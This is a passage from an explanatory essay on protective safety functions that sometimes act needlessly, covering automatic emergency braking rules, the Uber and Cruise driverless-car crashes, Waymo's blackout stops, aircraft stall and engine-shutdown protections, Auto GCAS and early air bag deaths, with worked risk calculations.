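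Manufacturers may not provide a general off switch for AEB except in police cars, though AEB may switch off in certain modes, such as towing. The car must also monitor itself for faults, including blocked sensors, and tell the driver about them. False alarms may have made pilots distrust the Trident's stick pusher enough to disable it when it was working correctly, and the ban on a switch guards against the same problem in cars. The ban also leaves a driver whose car brakes needlessly every week little choice but to have it repaired or stop driving it.

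#### Status in late 2026

Most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the date to 1 September 2031. It still has to take public comments and issue a final rule, although its headline, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reads as if the change were settled.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, opposed the standard from the start. It said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" and challenged it in court in January 2025 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). By April 2026 the case was on hold while the government reviewed the rule.

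NHTSA's reason for the delay is that the technology has advanced less than the agency expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. NHTSA is also asking the public for data on needless braking, including its safety risks. A manufacturer could pass the high-speed tests by making its system brake on weaker evidence, which would make needless braking more likely.

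The delay also means the standard will save fewer lives. According to Harris and colleagues, NHTSA estimated that it would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. Once every car on the road complies, the number of lives saved each year roughly equals the number that one year's production of cars would save over its lifetime. If two years' production didn't comply, up to about 720 more people would therefore die, spread over the many years that people drive those cars. The real loss should be smaller, because nearly all new cars already have some form of AEB and some will meet the standard early.

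*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary. The group found it odd that the government was also speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking.

In the investigations above, needless braking caused nowhere near 720 deaths, so by itself it is a weak reason to wait. It would be a stronger reason if the data NHTSA requested showed that cars able to pass the tests brake needlessly far more often than today's cars.

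### Uber's one-second delay

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash shows how measures against false alarms helped prevent the car from braking.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier movements when predicting her path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact.

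Even then the car didn't brake. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they had programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, before any emergency braking. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over. When it ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The software was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

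When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at about 43 mph. Braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared, the most Uber's software allowed, would have cut the impact speed to less than 20 mph, not counting the time the brakes take to build up force. The rule about preventing the collision completely was a separate mistake, since a slower impact is much easier to survive.

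The car was a Volvo with its own AEB, which Uber disabled whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and partly because both might try to control the brakes. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its AEB avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was simulating its own product, so this is not the strongest evidence, but the result is plausible for a slow pedestrian on an open road.

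Uber had some reason to fear needless braking. In the 18 months before the crash, its test cars had 37 other crashes while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB's count doesn't show how many of these followed a false alarm.

In the break-even formula, Uber lowered the rate of unneeded action, *m*, by greatly raising the chance of failure to act, *q*. It relied on the safety driver to act when the system didn't. But she was watching a television programme on her phone, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's poor safety management contributing. If the software produced too many false alarms to be allowed to brake, it wasn't ready for public roads. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and left Volvo's braking switched on.

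### When a driverless taxi stops

A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so when its software can't continue safely, the car stops where it is or pulls over. Engineers call this stopped state a minimal risk condition. Like any other protective function, stopping can itself cause harm.

Automatic braking sometimes harms passengers. In 2020, a passenger in Columbus, Ohio, fell from a seat when a driverless EasyMile shuttle braked suddenly at about 7 mph. Automotive Fleet reports that EasyMile had to suspend operations over needless braking.

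#### Cruise, October 2023

Stopping in a traffic lane is also dangerous, because another vehicle may hit the stationary car. Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, therefore programmed its cars to pull over after some kinds of collision.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the taxi was programmed to pull over. It started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

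The brakes and steering did what the software commanded, and there had been a real collision. But it was not the minor side impact for which pulling over was appropriate, so this is best classed as an unneeded action. Remaining still would have been safer for her. After other collisions, though, doing so could leave passengers exposed to fast traffic. Neither remaining still nor pulling over is safe in every case, so the car first has to determine what it hit and where the person is.

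Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after similar crashes. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven roughly 5 million miles without a driver. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is about 39% at a rate of one per 10 million miles and about 5% at one per 100 million, so the accident is some evidence for the more pessimistic end of the range.

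For comparison, about 1.3 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Cruise's range equals one to ten collisions over the same distance. Not all of these would be fatal, but a single fault in a fallback manoeuvre could have added noticeably to the service's total risk.

#### Waymo, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo driverless taxis stopped at some of the junctions without working lights and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

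Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed.

Suppose, for illustration, that staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If 30 arrive each minute, hardly any car waits long. If 100 arrive, the queue grows by 60 a minute, so after ten minutes it holds 600 requests and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front. One car waiting at a junction is a nuisance, but dozens waiting during a blackout can obstruct fire engines and ambulances when the city most needs them.

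The average harm of a stop, *c*, therefore depends on how many other cars are stopping at the same time, just as the harm of a protective relay disconnecting a power line depends on how many other lines are being disconnected. Estimates from ordinary days, when dark traffic signals are rare and staff respond quickly, would have missed this. After the blackout, Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This should reduce needless stops, but a car that relies less on confirmation may also enter a junction when it shouldn't.

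### Estimating needless braking by a trained network

In most of these cars, a neural network trained on examples helps identify what lies ahead. As with learned functions in aircraft, tables of component failures don't cover the network's mistakes, and it may repeat a mistake whenever it receives a similar image.

Developers have to estimate the rate from driving data instead. Suppose a fleet drives 50 million hours in a month and records 10,000 emergency brakings. Reviewers examine a random sample of 500 recordings and find no real hazard in 50 of them. If the same 10% applies to the rest, there were about 1,000 needless brakings, or one per 50,000 hours. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true number was probably between 740 and 1,260.

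Reviewers will disagree about some recordings because it can be unclear whether a car that braked for a cyclist prevented a crash or merely startled someone. Salako and Muhammad raised this difficulty. The sample also leaves out hazards the car missed, because the car didn't brake for them. To find those, developers need crash records and recordings of drivers braking or swerving at the last moment.

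Complaints are a poor substitute for recordings because publicity may prompt owners to report braking they would otherwise have ignored. NHTSA noticed that complaints about Teslas rose around the time of a recall, news reports and the opening of its own investigation, so a rise in complaints doesn't prove a rise in *m*.

#### Errors cluster in unfamiliar scenes

The average rate of needless braking depends on where the cars drive. Suppose a network brakes needlessly once in 100,000 hours in familiar scenes but once in 100 hours in unfamiliar ones, such as an unusual bridge in low sun. If unfamiliar scenes make up 1% of driving, the overall rate is about one in 9,100 hours. If they make up only 0.1% of the test driving, the rate measured in testing will be about one in 50,000 hours, less than a fifth of the overall rate.

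Developers can correct for this by measuring each type of scene separately and weighting the results by how common it is in real use. The weighting lets them collect extra driving in rare scenes, or simulate those scenes, without overcounting them. This method still misses types of scene that nobody thought to list.

Clustering also weakens the 3/T bound on the rate of unneeded action. A thousand cars that pass the same junction every day soon accumulate many hours without unneeded action, but those hours test the network on much the same scene. They are weak evidence of how it will behave at a junction in another city. A safer estimate comes from grouping the data by place and weather and checking how much the rate varies between groups.

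#### A software update changes the whole fleet

Worn parts usually fail one vehicle at a time, but a software update can give thousands of cars the same fault overnight. Tesla recalled cars in October 2021 because, after an update, a communication fault between two computer chips could make some of their neural networks run irregularly. The networks could then misjudge the speed of other vehicles, which triggered false warnings and braking. Tesla could also withdraw the update remotely, within about a day.

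NHTSA's later investigation of Tesla shows both effects. The complaint and field data partly matched Tesla's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. In early 2022, Tesla released updates meant to reduce unexpected braking, and reported incidents eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, although declining publicity may explain part of the fall.

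Each update restarts the count of hours without needless braking, so developers need to gather new evidence quickly. One way is to run the new software in customers' cars without control of the brakes and record when it would have braked. If 500,000 cars each drive an hour a day, they produce 3.5 million hours of driving in a week. If the software would never have braked needlessly in that week, developers could be 95% confident that its rate of needless braking is below about once per 1.2 million hours, provided the driving was varied enough.

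A silent trial can't show what would have happened after the car braked, such as whether the driver behind would have stopped in time. Developers can learn that only by giving the software control, and they can limit the danger by starting with a few cars. If the new version brakes needlessly once in 1,000 hours, releasing it to the whole fleet would cause about 500 needless brakings on the first day, while releasing it to 1% of the cars would cause about five, which may be enough to reveal the problem.

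An update meant to correct a fault also needs checking. Waymo taxis had been driving past stopped school buses with flashing red lights instead of stopping. Waymo finished installing a correction in every affected car on 17 November 2025. But in November 2026, NHTSA reported that most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date, and opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate.

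That count shows that the update didn't eliminate the problem, but not whether it reduced it. Waymo's cars may have met many more school buses after the update. Suppose they passed 10 of 1,000 stopped buses before the update and 20 of 10,000 after it (invented figures). Two-thirds of the incidents would have come after the update, although the rate had fallen by 80%. To judge the update, investigators need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered as well as how many they passed.

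## Designs that make malfunction rarer or milder

Designers of a dangerous protective function can try to make unneeded action rarer, which lowers *m* in the break-even formula, or milder, which lowers *c*. Either change usually makes the function miss more demands (*q* rises) or do less good when it acts (*b* falls).

### Voting between channels

A channel is a sensor together with the electronics that evaluate its reading. Let *f* be the chance that one channel misses a demand, and *s* the chance that it sends a false signal in a given hour.

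If either of two channels can trigger the function, it misses a demand only when both channels miss it, with probability f². It acts needlessly when at least one channel sends a false signal, with probability 1 − (1 − s)², or about 2s when s is small.

If both channels must agree before the system acts, needless action requires two false signals (s²), but one silent channel is enough to block the function, so the system misses about 2f of its demands.

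For larger groups, *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities* (Willeke, 2016) gives the probability that exactly *k* of *N* identical components fail as C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k). Here *p* is the probability that one component fails, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* components from *N*. A two-of-three vote fails if two or three channels fail. The probability of that is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 3p² when *p* is small.

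The table uses invented values of one in 100 for *f* and one in 10,000 per hour for *s*. The last two columns apply these values to the invented commuter aircraft, where a demand comes once in 10,000 hours, a successful action prevents 0.1 deaths and an unneeded action causes ten deaths.

| Channels that must signal | Misses a demand | Acts needlessly | Deaths prevented per million hours | Deaths caused per million hours |
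|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | *f*: 1 in 100 | *s*: 1 in 10,000 hours | 9.9 | 1,000 |
| Either of two | f²: 1 in 10,000 | 2s: 1 in 5,000 hours | 10.0 | 2,000 |
| Both of two | 2f: 1 in 50 | s²: 1 in 100 million hours | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| Two of three | 3f²: 1 in 3,300 | 3s²: 1 in 33 million hours | 10.0 | 0.3 |

Requiring two channels to agree doubles the missed demands compared with a single channel, but makes needless action 10,000 times rarer. For this aircraft, that turns a lethal device into a useful one. Adding a third channel makes almost no further difference, because it saves about 0.2 lives per million hours by catching missed demands and loses about as many through extra needless actions. If each demand were ten times as deadly, the third channel would be worth having, with a net saving of about 1.8 lives over the same period.

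The table treats two false signals in the same hour as simultaneous. But a channel that sticks in the "act" position may stay that way for much longer. If nobody notices for 100 hours, a false signal from the other channel at any point in that time will trigger a needless action. Under the both-of-two rule, needless actions would then occur about once in 500,000 hours instead of once in 100 million. A voting system therefore needs to report disagreements between channels promptly, which gives the crew one more alert to handle.

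### Shared causes

Multiplying the chances is correct only if the channels fail independently. Suppose one false signal in 100 comes from something that affects every channel at once, such as ice or a programming error. The function then acts needlessly about once in a million hours under any of these voting rules that require channels to agree. On the commuter aircraft, the both-of-two rule would cause about ten deaths per million hours and prevent 9.8. Adding more identical channels would not help.

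In a voting system, ordinary faults so seldom coincide that even a very rare shared cause can account for most needless actions. Willeke gives an example of a shared cause, a voltage surge that trips a circuit breaker and also damages a power supply, but he leaves strongly linked failures out of his model because they are usually rare. That is reasonable for his subject, the running time of particle accelerators, where ordinary faults cause most interruptions.

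A single fault can also cause a hazard and disable the protection against it. *Consultation Paper Deviation UK.DEV.E.0001 Issue 1* (2024), from Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, describes an engine controller with two channels, each able to detect an engine running away to high thrust. One faulty processor could cause the runaway and also corrupt the throttle signals that both channels used to recognise it. The fault would have to corrupt several specific signals in a particular way, and the manufacturer had never seen that processor cause excess thrust in service. The regulator proposed to accept the design for up to 1,000 flights or three years per aircraft, until new software removed the weakness.

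One remedy is to use different kinds of evidence. Curran, Kennings and Shin (2024), in *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes*, point out that the two vanes on a Boeing 737 MAX face the same weather and could agree on a wrong value. They suggest that the load on the aircraft in a turn, measured in g, could have provided a separate check. Ice on a vane would not affect that measurement. But an aircraft can also stall slowly, without a high load, so a system that required a high load before acting would sometimes fail to act when it was needed.

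### Checking the signal: Qantas Flight 72

A function can also check a reading before acting on it, for example by ignoring any value that jumps too suddenly. This lowers *m*, but it delays the response to a real emergency, and an unforeseen pattern of errors may still pass the check.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth. Its flight computers received the angle of attack from three separate data units and could lower the nose automatically if the angle became dangerously large. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *In-flight upset* (2011), one unit began sending brief, false spikes, probably because it was attaching the label for one measurement to the value of another.

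To guard against this, the computers compared the readings from all three units and normally averaged those from units 1 and 2. If either of those two suddenly differed from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked very well for single spikes, but not for several spikes 1.2 seconds apart, because a new spike could arrive just as the computers stopped using the remembered value.

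Two minutes after the spikes began, the computers pitched the aircraft down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but almost everyone who was not strapped in was thrown against the ceiling. A second, weaker pitch-down followed within three minutes. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts undone. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed safely.

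The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. It classed the effect as hazardous because it thought a worse outcome very unlikely. The permitted rate for hazardous effects is one in 10 million hours, so it concluded that the aircraft had met the requirement. The observed rate does meet it, but one event is weak evidence. By the same statistics that give the 3/T bound for a record with no events, one event in 28 million hours is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 5.9 million.

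#### Was the protection still worth having?

If a serious injury is arbitrarily counted as a tenth of a death and any other injury as a hundredth, Flight 72 did about as much harm as 2.3 deaths. A crash that killed 300 people would do as much harm as about 130 such flights. At one upset per 28 million hours, the protection does net good if it prevents one such crash per 3.7 billion hours. Even at one upset per 5.9 million hours, it would have to prevent only one crash per 770 million hours or so.

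The ATSB did not estimate how many stalls the protection prevents, but a crash less than eight months later suggests that the number is well above this low threshold. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The computers detected the inconsistent speeds and switched off the stall protection along with the autopilot. The pilots raised the nose and stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The protection might not have saved them, since it would have been working with bad data. But the crash shows that airline pilots can stall an A330, and that a check that turns off a function at the first sign of bad data may do so just when the crew is confused.

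Airbus redesigned the filter's algorithm, which removed the known fault and kept the protection. Finding that fault in advance was harder than fixing it. Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations had all missed it when Airbus developed the system in 1991 and 1992, and the data units had produced this type of fault only three times in 128 million hours of operation.

A check on sensor data also does not catch errors that arise later, inside the computer. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising on autopilot pitched down for four or five seconds, and at least 15 passengers reportedly needed hospital treatment. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, reports that Airbus ruled out every explanation it had considered except radiation changing a bit in a computer that moves the elevators. Airbus blamed intense solar radiation, but SIDC considers a cosmic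 ray more likely because no burst of solar particles was under way that day. Four weeks after the incident, Airbus recalled about 6,000 aircraft. By 1 December fewer than 100 were still waiting for the fix, which for many meant returning to an earlier version of the software.

### Limits on authority, duration and repetition

An authority limit reduces the harm a function does when it acts wrongly, as it sometimes will. Examples include the shortened stroke that the FAA prefers for stick pushers and the smaller total movement of the redesigned MCAS. Designers need to know the minimum force that still works, because a push too weak to end a stall has a *b* of zero but a *c* above zero.

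Shortening an action can reduce the harm by more than the same proportion. Halving the two-second push in the stick-pusher example would cut the initial drop from 64 feet to 16, because the distance grows with the square of the time. The pilots would also need less height to recover.

A limit on repetition matters most when the fault persists. Suppose a crew has a 95% chance of coping with each needless activation, independently of the others. Their chance of coping with every activation falls from 95% if the function can act only once to 36% if it acts 20 times, roughly the number on the Lion Air flight that crashed. In practice the odds after repeated activations would probably be worse, because incomplete corrections add up.

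However, some emergencies need a second action, as when a patient needs two shocks from a defibrillator. Designers can instead let the function act again only after the readings have returned to normal, as the new MCAS does. A stuck sensor then cannot trigger it repeatedly, although one with an intermittent fault, like the unit on Flight 72, might.

The limit should not depend on the part it guards against. If a programming error can produce both a false command and a false record of how far the surface has moved, a limit in the same program may fail too. A mechanical stop or a second computer is safer, but it adds weight and can itself jam or misfire.

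### Conditions that block action: the 787's engine shutdown

Some safety functions are dangerous only in certain situations, and designers can block them in those situations with what engineers call an inhibit. On the Boeing 787, Thrust Control Malfunction Accommodation (TCMA) stops an engine that stays at high power after the pilots have pulled its throttle back to idle. Stopping an engine on a runway is usually safe, but stopping both just after take-off could kill everyone on board, so TCMA is allowed to act only on the ground.

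An engineer who posts on a pilots' forum as tdracer traces the function to a 1997 accident involving a Boeing 737-200 (*ANA 787 Engines shutdown during landing*, 2019). A worn shaft slipped and gave the fuel control a false reading of falling engine speed, so the control opened the fuel valve fully. The crew abandoned the take-off, but the engine did not respond to the throttle and the aircraft ran off the side of the runway. Nobody was killed or seriously hurt, but the aircraft was written off. The FAA then stopped assuming that crews would always shut down a runaway engine in time.

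Later in the same thread, AAKEE (2025) and other contributors discuss Boeing's request for an exemption for the 787. In the request, Boeing puts the rate at about one runaway per 10 million flight hours on existing aircraft and states that no runaway had led to a reported serious injury. When one contributor asks why Boeing did not redesign the shaft, Tdracer answers that every engine has a single valve that meters its fuel, so other single faults could still cause a runaway even with a better shaft.

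*Thrust control malfunction accommodation system and method*, a Boeing patent by Ostrom, Brown and colleagues, describes how software recognises a thrust control malfunction. The software keeps a limit slightly above the power the pilots have asked for. When they pull the throttle back, the limit falls at the rate a healthy engine slows down, plus a margin. The software cuts off the fuel if the aircraft is on the ground, the throttle is at idle and the engine's power is above the limit.

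Each engine has two channels that run this software, and either can stop the engine on its own. This either-of-two rule makes a missed runaway very unlikely but roughly doubles the chance of a needless shutdown. It also lets an aircraft fly for a limited time with one channel out of order without losing the protection.

#### The landing at Osaka

On 17 January 2019, an All Nippon Airways 787 landed at Osaka's Itami airport, and both engines stopped just after the pilots selected reverse thrust. The aircraft rolled about 8,000 feet and stopped on the runway. According to AVweb's *Engines Quit On Landing 787*, the crew and technicians tried for 40 minutes to restart the engines before a tug towed the aircraft away. An inspection found nothing wrong with the engines. Aviation Safety Network's *Incident Boeing 787-8 Dreamliner JA825A, Thursday 17 January 2019* lists 118 people on board and no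 injuries.

Boeing had warned airlines that TCMA could activate if pilots selected full reverse before the aircraft had completely switched to ground mode. The software on both engines apparently wrongly classified the resulting combination of throttle positions and engine speeds as a runaway. A second engine normally protects an airliner if one fails, but here both engines ran the same logic and received the same lever movements at the same moment.

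Forum contributors disagreed about how much this mattered. One asked what would have happened if the pilots had needed to take off again or to use reverse thrust to avoid running off the end of the runway. Another replied that manufacturers tell pilots to commit to stopping once they have selected reverse, and that this aircraft stayed on the runway. Both points are fair, since a needless shutdown after landing does little harm on a long, dry runway but more on a short or icy one.

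#### Why so much depends on the air/ground check

The same shutdown in the air could be catastrophic. As an invented example, suppose each of an engine's two channels wrongly detects a runaway once in a million hours, so each engine has a false detection once in 500,000 hours, and one false detection in 100 affects both engines. Without the air/ground check, the aircraft would lose both engines about once in 50 million hours, which is 20 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. A check that wrongly shows "ground" during one flight hour in 1,000 would reduce the rate to once in 50 billion hours.

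Nearly all of the design's safety in flight therefore depends on the check, and the calculation holds only if the check fails independently of the engine software. That assumption is least likely to hold during landing, because the aircraft changes from air to ground mode while the pilots are moving the throttles quickly. During a climb, a false "ground" signal alone should have no effect, because the throttles are well above idle.

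Tdracer says the air/ground logic is robust and treats the aircraft as flying when its state is uncertain. That is the right default, since a runaway on the ground is rare and often manageable. But it means TCMA does nothing in the last seconds before touchdown, when Boeing found that the combination of an engine at high thrust and a strong crosswind might be uncontrollable. The FAA's *Petition For Exemption* (2016) records that Boeing asked to be exempted from the ban on dangerous single failures in that case. Boeing argued that it did not expect such a catastrophe in the life of the whole 787 fleet, but the ban applies however improbable the failure is.

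TCMA can also fail to act. In the FAA's *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; The Boeing Company* (2016), Boeing said TCMA needed a design change to deal correctly with some single faults that cause high thrust. Boeing planned to include the change in new aircraft by the end of 2018.

TCMA is expected to reduce harm only slightly because the hazard is so rare. In the late 1990s, a committee of regulators and manufacturers decided that requiring major changes to existing aircraft would not be in the public interest. New designs got TCMA because of the rule on single failures. It is probably still worth having as long as its own errors occur only on the ground, since a runaway engine could send an aircraft into another aircraft or a terminal.

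The preliminary report on the Air India 787 that crashed seconds after leaving Ahmedabad in June 2025 points away from TCMA, which some commentators had suspected. The cockpit fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff" within a second of each other (Sexton (2025), in *Air India crash linked to sudden fuel switch shutdown*). TCMA doesn't move those switches; it cuts the fuel through relays in the engine controls. The investigators had not explained how or why the switches moved, and India's government told the Supreme Court on 18 November 2026 that the final report was two to three weeks away (James (2026), in *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told*).

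### Overrides and off switches

A person can limit the harm from an unneeded action only by noticing, understanding and stopping it before the damage is done. No switch could have helped with the first pitch-down on Flight 72, which was over in less than two seconds, half the time certification rules usually allow pilots to recognise a fault and react. People do much better when the danger develops slowly or looks familiar. Tdracer recalls a Boeing 747 on which an outer engine ran away during take-off. The crew stopped the aircraft from about 60 knots, shut the engine down and stayed within about five feet of the centre line.

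An override can also stop a correct action, as the Trident's crew did. Let *k* be the share of the harm from unneeded actions that the override prevents, and *w* the share of the function's benefit that people throw away by using it wrongly. The override helps when

k × (harm caused) > w × (harm prevented)

Suppose a switch lets pilots avoid half the harm from the function's unneeded actions, but they wrongly cancel a tenth of its successful ones. The switch is worthwhile if the function causes more than a fifth as much harm as it prevents. With the both-of-two rule, the commuter aircraft's function prevents 9.8 deaths per million hours and causes 0.1, so the switch would save 0.05 lives and lose about one. If one false signal in 100 has a shared cause, the function causes about ten deaths over the same period, and the switch would save about five lives.

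A very reliable function is a poor candidate for an off switch. But designers who misjudge shared causes will also misjudge whether the switch is needed, and they will discover the mistake only after someone has needed it. This risk is a good reason to keep an override on a new function with little service history, even when the calculation slightly favors leaving it out.

Curran and colleagues object to always giving final authority to either the pilot or the automatic system. They reconstructed the old and new versions of MCAS in a flight simulator. When they fed in false vane readings for 20 seconds, the new version handled the fault but the old one did not. When they had the simulated pilot raise the nose too far, the old version prevented a stall but the new one did not. They propose software that gives priority to the pilot or the automatic system depending on the state of the aircraft.

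The simulation shows a drawback of giving the pilot priority. This drawback matters less on the 737 MAX than it might elsewhere, because EASA found that the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. The proposed referee would also be a protective function that could fail, including by overriding a pilot who is right. Its designers would need to show that this happens less often than pilots stall the aircraft.

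A milder option is an override that works only while the pilot holds it. The pilot can stop a wrong action by the system at once, but the protection returns when the pilot lets go, so a hurried decision doesn't disable it for the rest of the flight.

### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls a fighter aircraft away from the ground if the pilot doesn't. The US Air Force began using it on the F-16 in 2014, mainly to protect pilots who have become disoriented, lost track of their height or fainted in a hard turn. Lockheed Martin started adding it to the F-35 in 2019, seven years ahead of schedule.

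Its engineers ranked their requirements, and avoiding a collision with the ground came last:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Avoid collisions.

The first requirement means that Auto GCAS should not put a safe aircraft in danger, so it should stay passive when there is good reason to doubt its data. The second is needed because fighter pilots fly low through valleys and dive at targets on purpose, and a system that interrupted them would spoil the mission. Pilots would also learn to switch it off, and would then lose its protection.

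Taken literally, this order would rule out the system altogether, because anything that can move the controls has some chance of doing harm. It makes more sense as a way to settle design disputes. The engineers reject a change that would produce a few more rescues but many more interruptions. An expected-harm calculation might justify the same change, but only if it left out the pilots who would turn the system off.

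#### Waiting until the last moment

Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored terrain map. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, at about 5 g. The system does nothing while that path clears the ground with a margin to spare. When the margin is about to disappear, it warns the pilot and, if the pilot doesn't respond, flies the recovery and then returns control.

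An F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second over flat ground. If it pulls up at 5 g, it follows a curve with a radius of about 1,000 metres and loses about 135 metres before it levels out. (This leaves out the time needed to roll upright and build up the pull.) The aircraft descends 100 metres every second, so a system that acted three seconds before the last possible moment would have to start at about 435 metres. A pilot who planned to pull out at 300 metres would trigger that system on every dive, but would never trigger one that waited until the last moment.

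Waiting removes most needless recoveries without a better sensor, because a pilot who is in control has already pulled up. Longer waits on defibrillators work similarly. But waiting also leaves less margin for error. An error of 50 metres in the map or the aircraft's position might not matter at 435 metres, but it uses up more than a third of the height needed for the late recovery. Engineers can add a buffer for such errors, but every extra metre brings back some of the needless recoveries.

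#### Saves and needless recoveries

By the early 2020s, Auto GCAS had saved more than ten F-16 pilots. The evidence is unusually clear in some cases. In 2016 a student pilot fainted in a hard turn over Arizona, and his aircraft dived towards the ground. Auto GCAS pulled it up as he was regaining consciousness. In other cases the pilot was awake, and analysts have to judge whether he would have pulled up in time without the system.

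Needless recoveries are harder to count for the same reason. A pilot who felt in control may report an interruption where an analyst would see a rescue. But the system could make many needless recoveries and still save more lives than it took. If one needless recovery in 1,000 killed the pilot (an invented and probably pessimistic figure) and each genuine one saved a life, ten saves would outweigh the deaths from any number of needless recoveries below 10,000.

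This tolerance exists partly because a needless recovery takes the aircraft up, away from the ground. The main dangers are then a collision with another aircraft in the formation or an injury from the sudden load. Stick pushers and MCAS lower the nose, so their designers must get the same safety from voting, limits and height.

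## When the people harmed are not the people protected

Any danger from Auto GCAS falls mainly on the pilot it protects. Early passenger air bags saved mostly adults but killed children, often in crashes the children would otherwise have survived. A safety system like this may save more people than it kills, but that doesn't settle whether it is acceptable for it to kill people who would have been safer without it.

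### Air bag deaths

An air bag must inflate in a fraction of a second, and the force can kill anyone too close. *Special Crash Investigations*, NHTSA's 2010 review of the first air bags, describes three groups at risk: babies in rear-facing child seats, whose heads were next to the bag; unbelted children, whom hard braking threw forward before the crash; and short drivers, who sat close to the steering wheel. In the fatal cases, the bags were responding correctly to real crashes. Many of those crashes would not otherwise have caused major injury, according to *Front Air Bag Nondeployments in Frontal Crashes*.

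NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) gives the American totals up to the end of 2008.

| Air bag | Estimated lives saved | People killed | Saved for each person killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's | 23,127 | 92 adults, 8 children | 231 |
| Passenger's | 5,117 | 13 adults, 183 children | 26 |

The count covers only deaths in minor and moderate crashes, which Kindelberger defines as those that change the car's speed by up to 24 mph. It leaves out anyone an air bag killed in a more violent crash, where it would be hard to show that the person would otherwise have lived.

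The passenger bag's early record was much worse. Based on Wiener's count of 32 child deaths, it saved about five lives for each child it killed. That ratio was probably too favourable, because an early count is likely to miss deaths that investigators have not yet found or confirmed. In NHTSA's 2009 count, air bags of both kinds had killed 39 children by the end of 1996, which lowers the ratio to about four.

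Of the 183 children killed by passenger airbags, 138 were unbelted or wrongly belted, 29 were babies in rear-facing seats, and eight were wearing lap and shoulder belts. In 1995, an airbag killed a five-month-old in a properly secured seat in a crash that changed the car's speed by less than 10 mph. Short drivers were also at particular risk. Of the 92 adult drivers killed, 33 were women no taller than 62 inches.

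NHTSA has a file on each of these deaths, but nobody, including the survivors themselves, knows which people air bags saved. The agency estimates their number from its finding that air bags reduce a driver's risk of death by 11% across all crashes. If 89 drivers die in cars with air bags, about 100 would have died without them, so the bags saved about 11.

### How the deaths fell

NHTSA kept air bags in use while it and the carmakers tried to make them safer. Ricardo Martinez, the physician who ran the agency at the time, compared the problem to choosing a dose of medicine, since the right power for an adult might be wrong for a child. The main remedies were:

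- **Rear seating.** NHTSA first warned parents about child seats in front of air bags in 1991. In 1996 a coalition of government, industry and safety groups began a much larger campaign, with almost $10 million in pledges.
- **Off switches.** From 1995, carmakers could fit a switch in new vehicles with no usable back seat. From November 1997, other owners could have one installed if NHTSA approved their request.
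- **Lower force.** In March 1997 NHTSA changed its crash test to allow weaker bags. Peak pressure fell by 13 to 16%, and the pressure rose 24 to 30% more slowly.
- **Sensing the occupant.** A rule issued in 2000 required bags that were safer for children and small adults. A carmaker could, for example, use a weight sensor in the seat to stop the bag inflating. Carmakers began to comply with the 2003 model year, and the rule covered all new cars and light trucks from September 2007.

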